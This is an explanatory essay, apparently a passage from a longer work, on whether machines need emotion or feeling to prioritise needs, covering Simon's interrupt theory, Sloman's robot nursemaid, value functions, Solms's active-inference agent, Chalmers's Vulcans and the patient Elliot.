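In 1963, the psychologist Ulric Neisser argued that computer programs did not think as people do, partly because human thinking is closely tied to emotion and nearly always serves several motives at once. Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, agreed that most programs of the time seemed to have a single goal and no emotion, and tried to show how a theory of information processing could account for emotion and multiple motives.

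He assumed that the brain does only a few things at a time. Such a brain can still serve many goals. It can queue them, so that someone who gets hungry while writing a letter finishes the letter and then eats. It can give a goal a regular slot, as people do with sleep. It can also pursue a goal while meeting several conditions, as a gentleman does if he will eat dinner only in a dinner jacket and with a knife and fork.

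A queue moves only when goals end, and Simon lists four ways a goal can end. The agent achieves it, achieves it well enough (*satisficing*), runs out of time, or runs out of methods to try. He calls the last two "impatience" and "discouragement", but he means rules that a program can follow, and chess programs already used such rules. He concludes that a processor can handle multiple needs and goals without any special mechanism for emotion.

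But a queue can't guarantee that the agent will meet a deadline. If the letter writer's curtains catch fire, she can't finish the letter first. Simon therefore adds an *interrupt system*. A noticing process runs alongside the main activity, or takes frequent short turns with it, and checks for conditions that call for a quick response. When it finds one, it suspends the current activity and starts another. The agent may go back to the first activity later or abandon it.

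Three kinds of thing can trigger an interrupt: sudden events such as a loud noise, bodily needs, and memories that make a person anxious. Simon suggests that each bodily drive rises with the hours of deprivation and becomes urgent at a threshold, which has to leave enough time to search for what is needed. If an animal can last 24 hours without water and may need six hours to find a stream, thirst should interrupt its other activity within 18 hours.

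He identifies this mechanism with emotion. On his account, an interrupting stimulus replaces the person's current goals, arouses the body and produces feelings. He focuses almost entirely on the change of goals. He assumes that the feelings result from the bodily arousal, which would make them a late effect of the interruption rather than its cause. He cites evidence that animals still behave emotionally after losing many of the connections between the central nervous system and the autonomic nervous system, which controls arousal.

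The theory also predicts that emotion should fade with practice. A new cyclist keeps breaking off a conversation to attend to the road, whereas a skilled one can talk while riding. As the interruptions become rarer, so do the signs of emotion. This matches everyday experience, but it counts against the view that emotion makes people good at handling urgent matters, because the most competent people are often the calmest. Emotion can also hinder action. If a frightening stimulus keeps interrupting a person's response to it, she may never manage an organised response.

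Emotion probably involves more than interruption. Simon doubted that his theory explained being deeply moved by music. Some interrupts also don't seem emotional. EPAM, a program from the early 1960s that simulated rote learning, would stop memorising one syllable when the next appeared, but there is no reason to think it felt startled.

Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) later developed a similar theory, in which emotions are disturbances that arise when something interrupts a person's goals or the goals conflict. Hyvärinen, in *Emotions and desires as interrupts*, counts expression, bodily change and conscious experience as parts of an emotion too. He distinguishes fear from detecting a threat, since an agent can detect a threat, judge that it isn't urgent, and carry on. He adds that emotions often trigger ready-made responses, such as freezing or fleeing. An animal is better off inheriting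 these responses, because learning them by trial and error could kill it.

### The robot nursemaid

An interrupt system needs some way to determine what may interrupt what. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher who worked on AI, spent much of his career on this problem. In *Why robots will have emotions*, Sloman and Croucher (1981) argued that emotions come from interactions among motives, beliefs and perceptions, for example when the violation of one motive disturbs processes that other motives started. *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing* (Beaudoin and Sloman, 1991) describes a design for an agent that would have to manage such interactions.

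The agent is a nursemaid in charge of a nursery of robot babies. The babies can fall into ditches, run out of battery, catch illnesses, and start hitting each other when an area gets crowded. The nursemaid cannot move, so she relies on simple robot nannies to report problems and carry out orders, such as taking a baby to the recharge point. New reports come in while she is still planning how to handle earlier ones, and she can't think about them all.

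Beaudoin and Sloman distinguish several properties of a goal:

- *Importance* is how much the goal matters, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. A means to a vital end may not be very important if there is another way to achieve the end.
- *Urgency* is how the costs and benefits depend on time. At a quarter to five, someone who wants to catch the five o'clock train has 15 minutes before it is too late. A student whose late essay loses five points a day has no such cut-off, but each day's delay costs her something.
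- *Insistence* is a quick, rough estimate of importance and urgency, which determines whether the goal gets any attention.

A filter compares each goal's insistence with a threshold and blocks any goal whose insistence falls below it. The threshold rises when the nursemaid is busy with something important and urgent. Insistence has to be a rough measure, because working out exactly how important a goal is would take the kind of thought the filter is there to save.

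In the design, when a baby gets near a ditch, a nanny sends a signal whose intensity is inversely proportional to the baby's distance from the edge. Suppose its insistence is 10 divided by that distance in metres. The threshold for interrupting the nursemaid is 2 when she is idle. It has risen to 5 because she is working out how to save a baby whose battery is almost flat, and she needs another 15 seconds to finish. Meanwhile, signals about three other babies arrive.

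| Baby | Distance from ditch | Movement | Insistence | Gets through at 2 | Gets through at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 4 m | Crawling towards it at 0.1 m per second | 2.5 | Yes | No |
| Ben | 1 m | Asleep | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Cy | 4 m | Running towards it at 1 m per second | 2.5 | Yes | No |

The filter handles Ada well, because she won't reach the ditch for 40 seconds and the nursemaid will be free in 15. But Ben interrupts the nursemaid unnecessarily, and Cy falls into the ditch four seconds later while she is still thinking about the battery. A threshold of 2.5 would have saved Cy, but it would also have let Ada interrupt. If the nannies calculated how soon each baby would reach the edge, the filter could distinguish Ada from Cy, but each signal would take longer to produce. Beaudoin and Sloman accept that a filter must be fallible to be quick.

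In their own scenario, the nursemaid first deals with an overcrowded area and then starts on a baby with a low battery. When she infers that an older baby is missing, she breaks off and asks every nanny for a view of its area. While she waits for news, she goes back to the battery. Meanwhile she ignores another baby whose charge is running low. The scenario illustrates the design but doesn't test it, so it is no evidence that the filter would keep many babies alive. But it shows how a system could interrupt a task, switch to another and resume the first by following steps a programmer could write down.

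### By-product or component?

The nursemaid's designers did not build in any emotions. In a 1990 message summarising the earlier argument, Sloman wrote that agents with limited resources and changing motives, in a largely unpredictable world, need mechanisms that can "INCIDENTALLY" generate emotional states. He added that an agent would also need mechanisms to monitor itself in order to feel those emotions.

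Suppose a baby has gone missing for good and the nursemaid can do nothing about it, but the goal of finding it stays highly insistent. The goal keeps getting through the filter and disrupting her plans for the other babies. This resembles grief, though the design contains no grief component. Similarly, a computer can spend most of its time moving data in and out of memory, which engineers call thrashing. They don't build a component to do this; it results from the way memory management works under too heavy a load.

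In 1999 Sloman wrote that "mechanisms required for intelligence sometimes produce emotions", but denied that this makes emotions necessary for intelligence. He objected on similar grounds to Damasio's inference from brain injuries that emotions are necessary. The title *Why robots will have emotions* is easy to misread on this point, and Ventura (2009), in *Emotions*, takes the paper to argue that artificial agents need emotional mechanisms.

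Alvarado, Adams and Burbeck (2002), researchers at IBM, admire Sloman's architecture but argue in *The Role of Emotion in an Architecture of Mind* that it may not work without a dedicated emotion mechanism. This mechanism would coordinate different levels of the system, allow flexible responses to new situations, and help the system learn what things mean from experience and acquire goals and act on them. Without it, they argue, a designer would have to specify every trigger and response in advance. They also deny that people ever think without emotion. Even guilt, Sloman's example of an emotion that need not involve the body, comes with a measurable stress response.

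The point about guilt concerns human brains, and Sloman could accept it without changing his view of design. The point about coordination is more relevant, because a mind with many processes needs some way to direct them all to an emergency. But Alvarado and colleagues concede that a designer might not call the coordinating processes in a computer "emotional", and if so, much of the disagreement is about that word. An argument from human psychology can't settle the remaining engineering question of whether one central mechanism would work better than many local ones.

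In *Do intelligent robots need emotion?* (2017), Pessoa argues that designers should build emotion and motivation into every part of a robot's architecture, so that the significance of things affects all of its computations. He describes emotion as a set of mechanisms that help an agent take account of the costs and benefits of what it perceives and might do. In his view, a separate emotion module that boosted some signals would not be enough, because in the brain emotion is interlocked with perception, thought and action.

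This is a reasonable description of brains, but robots don't have to be organised the same way. A system in which everything affects everything else is also harder to test and repair. And some programs already come close to what Pessoa describes. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, uses a neural network to estimate how promising each move is and how good the resulting position would be. These estimates of significance guide every step of its search, though few people would say that it has emotions. Perhaps robots need valuation rather than emotion, which is the form valuation takes in animals.

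### Interrupts and alarms in machines

Computers have had interrupts since before Simon wrote. When data reaches a network card, the card sends a signal to the processor. The processor finishes its current instruction, saves its place, runs a short routine that deals with the data, and returns to what it was doing. It doesn't have to keep checking the card for new data. It can also mask less important interrupts while it handles a more important one, much as the nursemaid's threshold rises when she is busy.

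The computer that guided Apollo 11 to the Moon used simple priorities to handle an urgent problem. During the descent in July 1969, a radar problem gave the computer extra work, and it ran out of room for new jobs. It raised alarms, restarted itself, dropped less important jobs and kept steering the spacecraft. It did this without anything like worry, although the alarms worried the astronauts and the engineers on the ground, who had to decide whether to abort.

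Software agents can also use alarms to manage their attention. In *Alarms*, Norman and Long consider an agent that creates its own goals. Because the agent may generate many goals, with only a few relevant at any one time, Norman and Long propose alarms as a heuristic for controlling which goals it reasons about.

These examples refute the claim that an interrupt is emotional by definition. They are a weaker reply to Alvarado and colleagues, because Apollo's engineers had decided in advance which jobs mattered. A machine can rely less on such decisions if it learns what is normal and raises an alarm at anything unusual. Banks' fraud detectors do this with card payments, and can flag a trick that no programmer had thought of. But an unusual event isn't necessarily a serious one. Human emotions can also misjudge how serious a threat is. *Emotions and desires as interrupts* points out that people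 tend to fear snakes and spiders more than cars, which are far more dangerous in a modern city.

Hyvärinen also explains why emotional interrupts are so hard to suppress. They often have to break into conscious thinking, so they would be useless if a person could turn them off whenever they were annoying. He compares this to switching off a fire alarm because it is too loud. This is a good reason to put some interrupts beyond the control of whatever they interrupt, but it is not by itself a reason for them to be felt. Engineers do the same with certain hardware faults, which trigger an interrupt that the processor can't mask.

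### What to leave out

An agent that has stopped to look still has to work out which facts bear on the problem. In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), Dennett imagined a robot that has to fetch its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The battery and the bomb are on the same wagon, so when the robot pulls the wagon out, the bomb comes too. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions, but the bomb goes off just after it has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but it is still outside the room, listing thousands of irrelevant consequences to ignore, when the bomb goes off.

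The philosopher Ronald de Sousa, in *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987), argued that emotions help people avoid this fate. Logic determines what follows from a set of beliefs, but not which of the endless consequences are worth drawing or when to stop. An agent can't solve this by checking each fact for relevance, because the checking never ends either. De Sousa argued that emotions control salience, meaning what a person notices, which questions she asks and which inferences she makes. Someone afraid of the bomb thinks about where it is and how to get away from it, not about the colour of the walls.

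A simple stopping rule can solve part of this problem without emotion. A program can stop when its time is up or when it has found something good enough, as in Simon's rules for ending a goal. Beaudoin and Sloman also discuss *anytime algorithms*, which produce a rough plan quickly and improve it for as long as time allows, so an agent can stop whenever it has to and still have a plan to act on.

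But a time limit doesn't help an agent choose where to start. A robot that stops after ten seconds may have spent all ten thinking about the walls. Choosing where to start is the stronger part of de Sousa's argument, and a learned sense of what is promising might answer it. In the matches that DeepMind reported in 2018, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions a second, while its opponent Stockfish examined about 60 million. AlphaZero still won, because its network directed the search to the most promising moves.

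De Sousa could reply that the rules of chess fix everything that can matter, while a nursery or an office is more open. The language models tested on PROBE had no list of what was relevant. They did far better than chance but still missed the hidden obstacle more than half the time, so their results hardly prove that selection without emotion works well. Something emotion-like inside the models may also help them select, which would fit de Sousa's view.

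De Sousa's own solution is also incomplete, because fear can make the bomb salient only if some process has already identified it as dangerous. He thinks people learn their emotions from typical situations early in life, which he calls *paradigm scenarios*, so that a new situation evokes the emotion that went with a similar one. A machine might also learn from past cases what to look at. The emotion then guides attention because it stores information about relevance gained through evolution and experience, and other stores of that information could do the same.

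### Judging progress on the way

An agent may need to stop working because the work is going badly, even if nothing has interrupted it. The psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier (1990), in *Origins and Functions of Positive and Negative Affect*, proposed that feelings help with this. They describe two feedback loops. One compares a person's current state with her goal and tries to reduce the discrepancy. The other measures how fast the discrepancy is shrinking and compares that with the rate she needs or hopes for. Feelings come from the second loop, so people feel good when they progress faster than that rate and bad when they progress more slowly.

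Suppose two students each aim to write 500 words of a dissertation a day. Priya has 9,000 words left but wrote 800 today, 300 above her target. Tom has 2,000 left but wrote 100, 400 below his. Carver and Scheier predict that Priya will feel better about her dissertation than Tom will about his, although she has much more left to write.

Lawrence, Carver and Scheier (2002) gave people false feedback on a series of judgments. Some participants seemed to start badly and improve, while others seemed to start well and get worse, but everyone finished on the same score. Those who seemed to improve ended up in a better mood, so mood depended on the direction of change and not just on the final score.

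In later work, Carver connected this to priorities. Bad feelings signal that a goal needs more attention, as in Simon's theory, while good feelings let a person ease off and attend to something else. If Priya is ahead, she can do her laundry. This makes affect useful for dividing effort among goals, though the experiments don't show that only affect could do it. A navigation app also compares a driver's progress with an expected time, and suggests another route when the current one gets too slow.

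Reinforcement learning has a signal of its own for judging progress. The value function V(s) estimates how much future reward to expect from state s. After each step to a new state s′, the agent calculates the *prediction error*:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

This works like the error the heating controller learned from, with r for the reward and γ for the discount, but it applies to states rather than actions. δ is positive when things turn out better than the agent expected and negative when they turn out worse.

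Suppose a chess program receives a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, with γ = 1. It values its current position at 0.6, then makes a bad move, loses its queen, and values the new position at 0.2. No reward has arrived, so δ = 0 + 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. The program can learn from the mistake at once, even if the game goes on for another 50 moves. If it had moved to another position it valued at 0.6, δ would have been zero.

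Brains seem to use something similar. Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, showed that the firing of dopamine neurons in monkeys resembles δ. The neurons respond to unexpected juice, stop responding to juice that a cue has predicted, and fall silent when predicted juice fails to arrive. Rutledge and colleagues (2014) asked people how happy they were while they gambled for small sums. Their happiness depended less on their total winnings than on whether recent outcomes had beaten their expectations.

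Carver and Scheier meant something slightly different from prediction error, because people can fall short of a standard just as they expected to. If Tom has flu and correctly predicts that he will write only 100 words, there is no prediction error, but he is still 400 words behind and may well feel bad about it. An agent that needs to notice slow progress should therefore compare its rate with the rate its deadline requires, as well as with its predictions.

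### Sutskever's comparison

In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, described a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man then took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that he might have lacked something like a value function, which lets an agent judge how it is doing before it finishes a task. His examples were losing a piece in chess and realising, a long way into a maths or programming problem, that an approach is unpromising.

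He also said that anything an agent can do with a value function it can do without one, only more slowly. There is good evidence for this in some kinds of learning. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 without a learned value function. For each question, the model produced a group of answers, and the training method compared each answer's score with the group's average. This works, but each answer has to be finished before it can be scored.

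When an agent has to act, a slower method may never finish in time. If a chess program considers 30 moves in each position, looking four moves ahead, counting both sides, means considering 30⁴ lines of play, or 810,000. It can then use its value function to judge the resulting positions. To follow every line to the end of an 80-move game, it would have to consider about 10¹¹⁸ lines, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. It could instead play a few thousand random games from each position and count the wins, as Go programs used to do. That avoids a stored value function, but the program still has to estimate the value of each position, and it has to start again each time.

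If emotions act like a value function, Sutskever's remark supports the claim that they are useful in an agent's design, but counts against their being needed by definition. How useful they are depends on how much time the agent has.

Commentators on the interview doubted the comparison. One objection is that emotions carry more information than a single number. Fear and disgust are both unpleasant, but fear makes people run from a dog, while disgust makes them spit out bad milk. Emotions can also draw attention to something a person had missed. A designer could meet part of this objection by giving an agent several value functions, one for each need, but their estimates still wouldn't specify what had gone wrong or what to do about it.

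Another difficulty is that emotions seem to provide rewards as well as predict them. The tenth slice of cake brings less pleasure than the first, and boredom drives people to try something new. Sutskever noted that people's emotions lead them to pursue different rewards after a while. A value function can't do this because it only estimates rewards that something else has set, so in this respect emotions look more like part of the reward.

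Critics also questioned the story about the man with brain damage. He may have kept some of his emotions, and the injury may have damaged his reasoning directly. Even if the injury destroyed only his emotions, he might have done badly because his brain had always relied on them to make choices. A system built to choose in some other way might not have that problem.

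## Whether a need has to be felt to take priority

Priority formulas, interrupts and value functions are all calculations, and none of them refers to feeling. Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist at the University of Cape Town, thinks reflexes can meet an animal's needs in familiar conditions. When they can't, he thinks the animal has to feel its most pressing need in order to deal with it. If he is right, premise 3 of the common argument has some support from biology. But Solms rejects the argument's conclusion, and he and his colleagues are trying to build a machine that feels.

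### When reflexes run out

Solms and colleagues begin with homeostasis, the regulation that keeps variables such as body temperature within survivable limits. Animals have evolved reflexes that provide much of this regulation. An overheated mammal, for example, sweats and pants, which reliably cools it down.

Reflexes can fail in conditions they did not evolve for. Automatic breathing normally keeps an animal's blood gases in balance, but it isn't enough in a burning building, where the air contains too much carbon dioxide. Animals trapped there with only reflexes would behave more and more randomly. Only the few that happened to do the right thing would survive, and their offspring might inherit a new instinct. An animal that can feel has a better chance, because it can correct a mistake before the mistake kills it. If its air hunger eases as it crawls towards a door, it keeps going, and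 if the air hunger gets worse, it tries another way.

The burning building example shows that an animal in an unfamiliar situation needs a continuous measure of whether things are getting better or worse, but not that the animal has to feel this measure. A robot with a carbon dioxide sensor could keep moving while the reading fell and turn when it rose.

Solms and colleagues also hold that an animal feels only the needs that have taken priority. This would explain why the lecturer with a full bladder doesn't notice it until the lecture ends. But the example doesn't show whether feeling a need gives it priority or results from its priority.

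People sometimes give priority to a need they can't feel. Air hunger depends mainly on carbon dioxide, so a pilot whose cabin loses pressure may feel fine while her brain runs short of oxygen. If a warning light comes on, she stops what she is doing and puts on her mask. The light may frighten her, so emotion may still be involved, but she doesn't feel the lack of oxygen. Feeling the need would still be useful, because without the light she might pass out before she noticed anything wrong.

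### An agent with three needs

Solms and colleagues' agent with three needs never observes those needs directly. One simulator keeps track of its body and another keeps track of its surroundings, but the agent can't read the true values in either. It gets a limited set of sensory readings at each step and sends back an action. Solms and colleagues call this boundary a *Markov blanket*. The agent works roughly like this:

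1. *Infer.* It uses the readings and its past experience to estimate the state of its body and surroundings, with some degree of confidence.
2. *Prioritise.* Given its other needs and its opportunities, it gives priority to the need that most increases its confidence that it will survive.
3. *Choose.* It picks the course of action with the lowest expected free energy.
4. *Monitor.* It compares what happens with what it expected, and becomes more or less confident in what it is doing.
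5. *Repeat.* It keeps checking whether another need should take over.

Solms and colleagues suggest that the rise and fall of the agent's confidence in its survival is the physical basis of its affect.

Expected free energy, G, covers both how uncertain an action would leave the agent and how far from its preferred states. In its basic form,

G = −(expected information gain) − (expected preference score)

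The preference score is the logarithm of a number between 0 and 1, which is higher for outcomes the agent prefers more.

Hodson, Grimbly and colleagues (2023), in *Sophisticated Learning*, describe an early version of the architecture. Their agent lives on a 10 × 10 grid and needs food, water and sleep. It dies if it goes too long without any one of them, and the limits are 22 steps for food, 20 for water and 25 for sleep. The locations of all three depend on the season, which has a 5% chance of changing at each step. The agent can find out the season by visiting a hill, but it has to learn where things are in each season.

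Suppose the agent thinks all four seasons are equally likely and looks only one move ahead. It can visit the hill, where it would find no food but learn exactly which season it is. Or it can try a square that has food only in winter, and learn only whether it is winter. If the agent is slightly hungry, finding food scores ln 0.8 and finding none scores ln 0.2. If it is very hungry, the scores are ln 0.99 and ln 0.01.

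| | Hill | Winter square |
|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Expected preference score, slightly hungry | −1.6 | −1.3 |
| G, slightly hungry | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Expected preference score, very hungry | −4.6 | −3.5 |
| G, very hungry | 3.2 | 2.9 |

The slightly hungry agent visits the hill, and the very hungry one gambles on the square. An agent that plans further ahead may do the opposite. Hodson and colleagues' agents could look nine moves ahead. When the limits were extended to about 30 steps, the agents began by guessing the season and went to the hill only when another wrong guess was too likely to kill them.

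Hodson and colleagues compared four algorithms over repeated trials of up to 100 steps. Their new algorithm, Sophisticated Learning, takes account of what the agent would learn in each possible future. For instance, agents using it often went to the hill after finding food, to work out which season the food belonged to. By the 40th trial, these agents survived for an average of about 41 steps. Agents using its parent algorithm, which doesn't plan for learning in this way, survived for 38, and two kinds of Bayesian reinforcement learner survived for 30 and 28. When the agents already knew where everything was, the parent algorithm did worse than Bayesian reinforcement learning, probably because its agents visited the hill too often.

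These results are evidence that planning for learning helps, but not that feeling a need does, because all four algorithms worked with the same needs and Hodson and colleagues don't claim that any of the agents felt them. These agents also had exact information about how long they had gone without food, water and sleep. The agent that Solms and colleagues describe has to infer its needs, and their argument that it has feelings depends on its uncertainty about them. So the survival results don't test the part of the design that matters most to Solms and colleagues' theory.

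In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Affective Active Inference and Precision Estimation*, Timmer (2024) implements another version of Solms's idea in a program. Here affect consists in changes in *precision*, roughly the agent's confidence in a signal. A rise in precision counts as good and a fall as bad. The program adjusted the priority of its needs to fit the context. This result supports only the account of how needs get priority. Timmer takes it to support Solms's theory of affect and consciousness, but the program could do the same whether or not it felt anything.

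### The place preference test

Solms and colleagues want researchers to agree in advance on how to tell whether the agent feels anything, so that critics can't reject a test once the agent has passed it. In a straw poll at a 2024 conference on non-human consciousness in Kathmandu, the invited experts chose the *hedonic place preference* test as the one that gives the most compelling evidence of consciousness.

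An animal that regularly finds food in one corner of its tank will start to spend more time there. This is weak evidence of feeling, because natural selection has shaped animals to seek food. To test whether an animal feels pleasure, researchers give it a drug such as cocaine or morphine there instead. Zebrafish keep going back to that corner even though the drug meets no nutritional need, and a natural explanation is that they like how it makes them feel.

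Solms and colleagues predict that their agent would pass too, but they report no experiment. For example, they expect it to be drawn to a place where it gets the same readings it used to get with food. The agent would infer that it had a chance to reduce its hunger, give hunger priority and go there. Because it can't observe its body directly, it would go on believing for a while that it was getting closer to its preferred state. Eventually its real need would grow large enough to outweigh the misleading readings.

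Solms and colleagues acknowledge that passing the test would not be enough to show that the agent feels. A machine without feelings could also pass if a faulty sensor registered cocaine as nutritious. They think the mechanism is what matters, and that the drug isn't essential. An agent with the right architecture might feel something if it was merely pushed away from its preferred state and had to infer its condition under uncertainty.

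On this view, some ordinary machines might have feelings. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner estimates its battery charge from the voltage. It also monitors the heat of its motor and how full its dustbin is, learns which rooms get dirty, and stops cleaning when it becomes less confident of reaching its dock. It has several needs, is uncertain about them and ranks them according to context. Perhaps it feels something when its battery runs low, but most people would want a further reason to think so.

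### What the feeling would add

One objection to the theory is that the calculation already selects the need and the action, so a feeling would have no role. If "feeling" is just another name for the calculation, then saying that the agent must feel its need only means that it must do the calculation.

Solms and colleagues expect critics to say that their agent would pass the place preference test only because something had hijacked its reward signal. They reply that human addiction could be described the same way, yet addicts have feelings. Nobody can observe another creature's feelings directly, so we have to ask whether the mechanism behind its behaviour could reasonably be a basis for consciousness. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a mechanical explanation rules out feeling. But it doesn't show the agent's mechanism is enough to produce feeling, because addicts differ from the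 agent in many other ways.

Their main argument is that a feeling simply is a state that is good or bad for the organism, differs in kind from the organism's other needs, and takes priority over states the organism doesn't feel. If that is right, it makes no sense to ask what the feeling adds. Similarly, heat in a pan of water is the motion of molecules, so nobody asks what the heat adds to that motion in boiling the water.

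However, each of these features seems possible without feeling. Drought is bad for an oak, but it doesn't follow that the oak feels thirsty. A spreadsheet can keep weight and height in separate columns, and a processor can put one job ahead of another. Perhaps a state with all of these features has to be a feeling, but Solms and colleagues need to explain why the combination makes the difference. They say they use words such as "subjective" in a deflationary sense. This makes it easier to argue that the agent has subjective states, but harder to conclude from this that there is something it is like to be the agent.

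Solms and colleagues also argue by comparing feelings with colours. If one person's experience of red were swapped for another's experience of green, their behaviour might not change. But if pleasure were swapped for pain, people would make choices that eventually killed them, which suggests that feelings affect what people do. Solms and colleagues concede in a footnote that this shows only that if an affect is conscious, there are limits on what it can be like, not that every state with the same function is conscious.

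If the agent can rank its needs in situations nobody prepared it for, the common argument has a false premise whether or not the agent feels those needs. If it feels them, premise 4 is false, because a machine has affect, and if it feels nothing, premise 3 is false, because a machine has ranked its needs without affect. Someone who wants to keep both premises has to say that the agent will fail in such situations, or that what it does isn't really ranking.

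### Vulcans

In *Sentience and Moral Status*, the philosopher David Chalmers describes creatures that are conscious but have no affect. He calls them philosophical Vulcans, after the unemotional species in *Star Trek*. They see, think and act, but never experience pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. They can still have goals, such as advancing science or helping the people around them, because they judge these goals to be important and this judgment motivates them. Chalmers uses Vulcans mainly to argue that a being can matter morally without the capacity for affect, but if Vulcans are possible, a conscious being can also have priorities without it.

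A Vulcan in a burning building might notice that she was breathing fast, work out that she needed air, and head for the door. Solms and colleagues could reply that she would work this out too slowly. Their claim would then be about how useful feeling is, and experiments could test it. Or they could reply that a judgment that did everything air hunger does would be a feeling, so she wouldn't be a Vulcan. But they would then be treating their claim as true by definition, so no case could count against it.

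Chalmers knows of no actual human Vulcans. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who doesn't feel pain, comes fairly close to being half a Vulcan, since she feels little or no fear, anxiety or sadness but has plenty of positive experiences. People like her show that someone can manage without much negative affect, but this doesn't establish that anyone could manage with no affect at all.

Some philosophers doubt that Vulcans could be motivated at all. Chalmers quotes a passage in which Kant says that beings without pleasure or displeasure would know things "without being moved by them", however great their powers of cognition. Chalmers replies that people do many mundane things without pleasure, and that neuroscientists distinguish wanting something from liking it. This is good evidence that a particular action doesn't need pleasure, but weaker evidence that Vulcans could be motivated, because someone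 who takes the bins out without enjoying it can still feel pleasure and disgust, and these feelings may have shaped her habits.

Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, argues that moral status requires a capacity for pleasure or displeasure. According to Chalmers, Smithies also holds that nobody without affect has a justifying reason to act, and supports this with Quinn's example of a man who turns on radios. Chalmers answers that Vulcans differ from this man because they act on judgments about what is important. Even if Smithies is right about justification, a Vulcan might still put air ahead of research, though she would have no justifying reason to do so.

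### Machines with something at stake

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio point out that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. They argue that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have its own overall goal of preserving itself, as living things do. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains their suggestion that a robot might come to have feelings if it could sense threats to its existence.

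Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tested whether a neural network would learn better if what it classified could affect it. The network classified handwritten digits, which could change its learning rate, the setting that controls how much it changes after each example. Digits from 0 to 4 could lower the rate, and digits from 5 to 9 could raise it. After every 100 images, the network used its guess about the current digit to predict how "ingesting" it would change the rate. It then simulated learning from recent images at the current and changed rates, and accepted the change only if the changed rate made it more accurate.

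Man and colleagues made the task harder by randomly choosing two digits and swapping their labels, so that, for example, every 0 became a "nine" and every 9 a "zero". They compared the network with needs to one with a fixed learning rate and one whose rate changed at random. With no swaps, the fixed-rate network was the most accurate, and the network with needs was only slightly less accurate than it at up to about ten swaps per pass through the data. At 500 swaps per pass, or one every 100 images, the fixed-rate network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the network with needs kept improving. When periods of frequent swaps alternated with calmer ones, the network with needs quickly raised its learning rate as swaps became frequent but was slow to lower it afterwards.

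Man and colleagues conclude that vulnerability can make a learner more adaptable, but the benefit may have come only from adjusting the learning rate. An ordinary program could test a slightly higher and a slightly lower rate on recent images and keep whichever worked better, without having anything like a need. Man and colleagues didn't include such a program, or compare their network with standard methods that adjust the size of each learning step. In their published algorithm, the effect of a digit also depends on how the network classifies it, not on its true label. If the network misreads a 9 as a 0, it only tests a lower rate instead of a higher one. The network is therefore less vulnerable to its mistakes than the comparison with eating suggests.

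Solms and colleagues say that their agent has something at stake, because a wrong inference about its needs can bring it closer to "oblivion". They contrast it with language models, whose mistakes don't affect their survival. They also claim some support from Anil Seth, who links consciousness to life. In a passage they quote, Seth accepts that robots with physical bodies could have real needs for energy and structural integrity, and therefore a real but non-biological form of homeostasis. On their reading, he also accepts that such robots would be artificially alive and conscious.

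Seth's concession is about physical robots, though, and the agent's body is a simulation. A robot with a flat battery stops working, but the computer running the agent doesn't lose power when the agent fails to find food. Seth also says these robots would lack *autopoiesis*, the process by which a living thing continually produces and maintains itself. Solms and colleagues reply that the neuroscientist Karl Friston has shown autopoiesis can be engineered too. But Friston's demonstration was itself a computer simulation, so it won't persuade anyone who thinks feeling depends on a real body.

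"Death" is also fairly mild in Hodson and colleagues' version of the agent. When the agent went too long without food, it received a penalty of 500 and the trial ended, but it kept everything it had learned for the next trial.

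## What damage to emotion does to human decisions

Even if machines can rank their needs without feeling, people might not be able to. Researchers can investigate this by studying patients in whom a tumour, stroke or head injury has damaged brain regions on which emotion depends. The best-known is Elliot, whom Marsh cites when she argues that an unfeeling machine could not decide. Researchers call him EVR in their papers.

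### Elliot's tests and Elliot's life

Elliot was in his thirties, with a family and a good job in business, when he began to have severe headaches. Damasio explains in his 1994 book *Descartes' Error* that a benign tumour the size of a small orange was pressing on both frontal lobes from below. Surgeons removed it, along with the frontal tissue it had damaged. The damage was mostly in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the region that Marsh says arbitrates between options. It affected both sides but went deeper on the right. The areas that control movement and language were intact.

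Elliot did well on almost every test psychologists gave him. His IQ was in the superior range, and he could remember groups of letters while counting backwards. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people sort cards by colour, shape or number, and have to notice when the examiner changes the rule. Many patients with frontal damage stick to the old rule, but Elliot switched easily. His results on a personality test were also normal.

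His life still fell apart. He needed prompting to get ready for work. When sorting a client's documents, he might spend a whole day reading one of them, or a whole afternoon deciding whether to sort by date, size or relevance. He did each step carefully but lost sight of its purpose. One employer after another dismissed him. Against his friends' advice, he put all his savings into a business with a disreputable partner and went bankrupt. He divorced, married a woman his family and friends disapproved of, and divorced again. He was also refused disability benefits for a time because several professionals had judged his mental faculties intact.

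Perhaps Elliot no longer knew how to behave with other people, or could not think of alternatives. Saver and Damasio (1991), in *Preserved Access and Processing of Social Knowledge*, tested this with five tasks:

- Suggest what someone who has broken a spouse's flowerpot could do to prevent an argument.
- Describe what might happen after a bank teller hands over too much money.
- Explain how a person could reach a social goal, such as making friends in a new neighbourhood.
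- Predict from a cartoon how a social situation will turn out.
- Decide whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife's life, and justify the answer.

Elliot matched or beat the comparison group on the tasks about options and consequences, and his moral reasoning was advanced. At the end of one session, after listing plenty of workable options, he smiled and said, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

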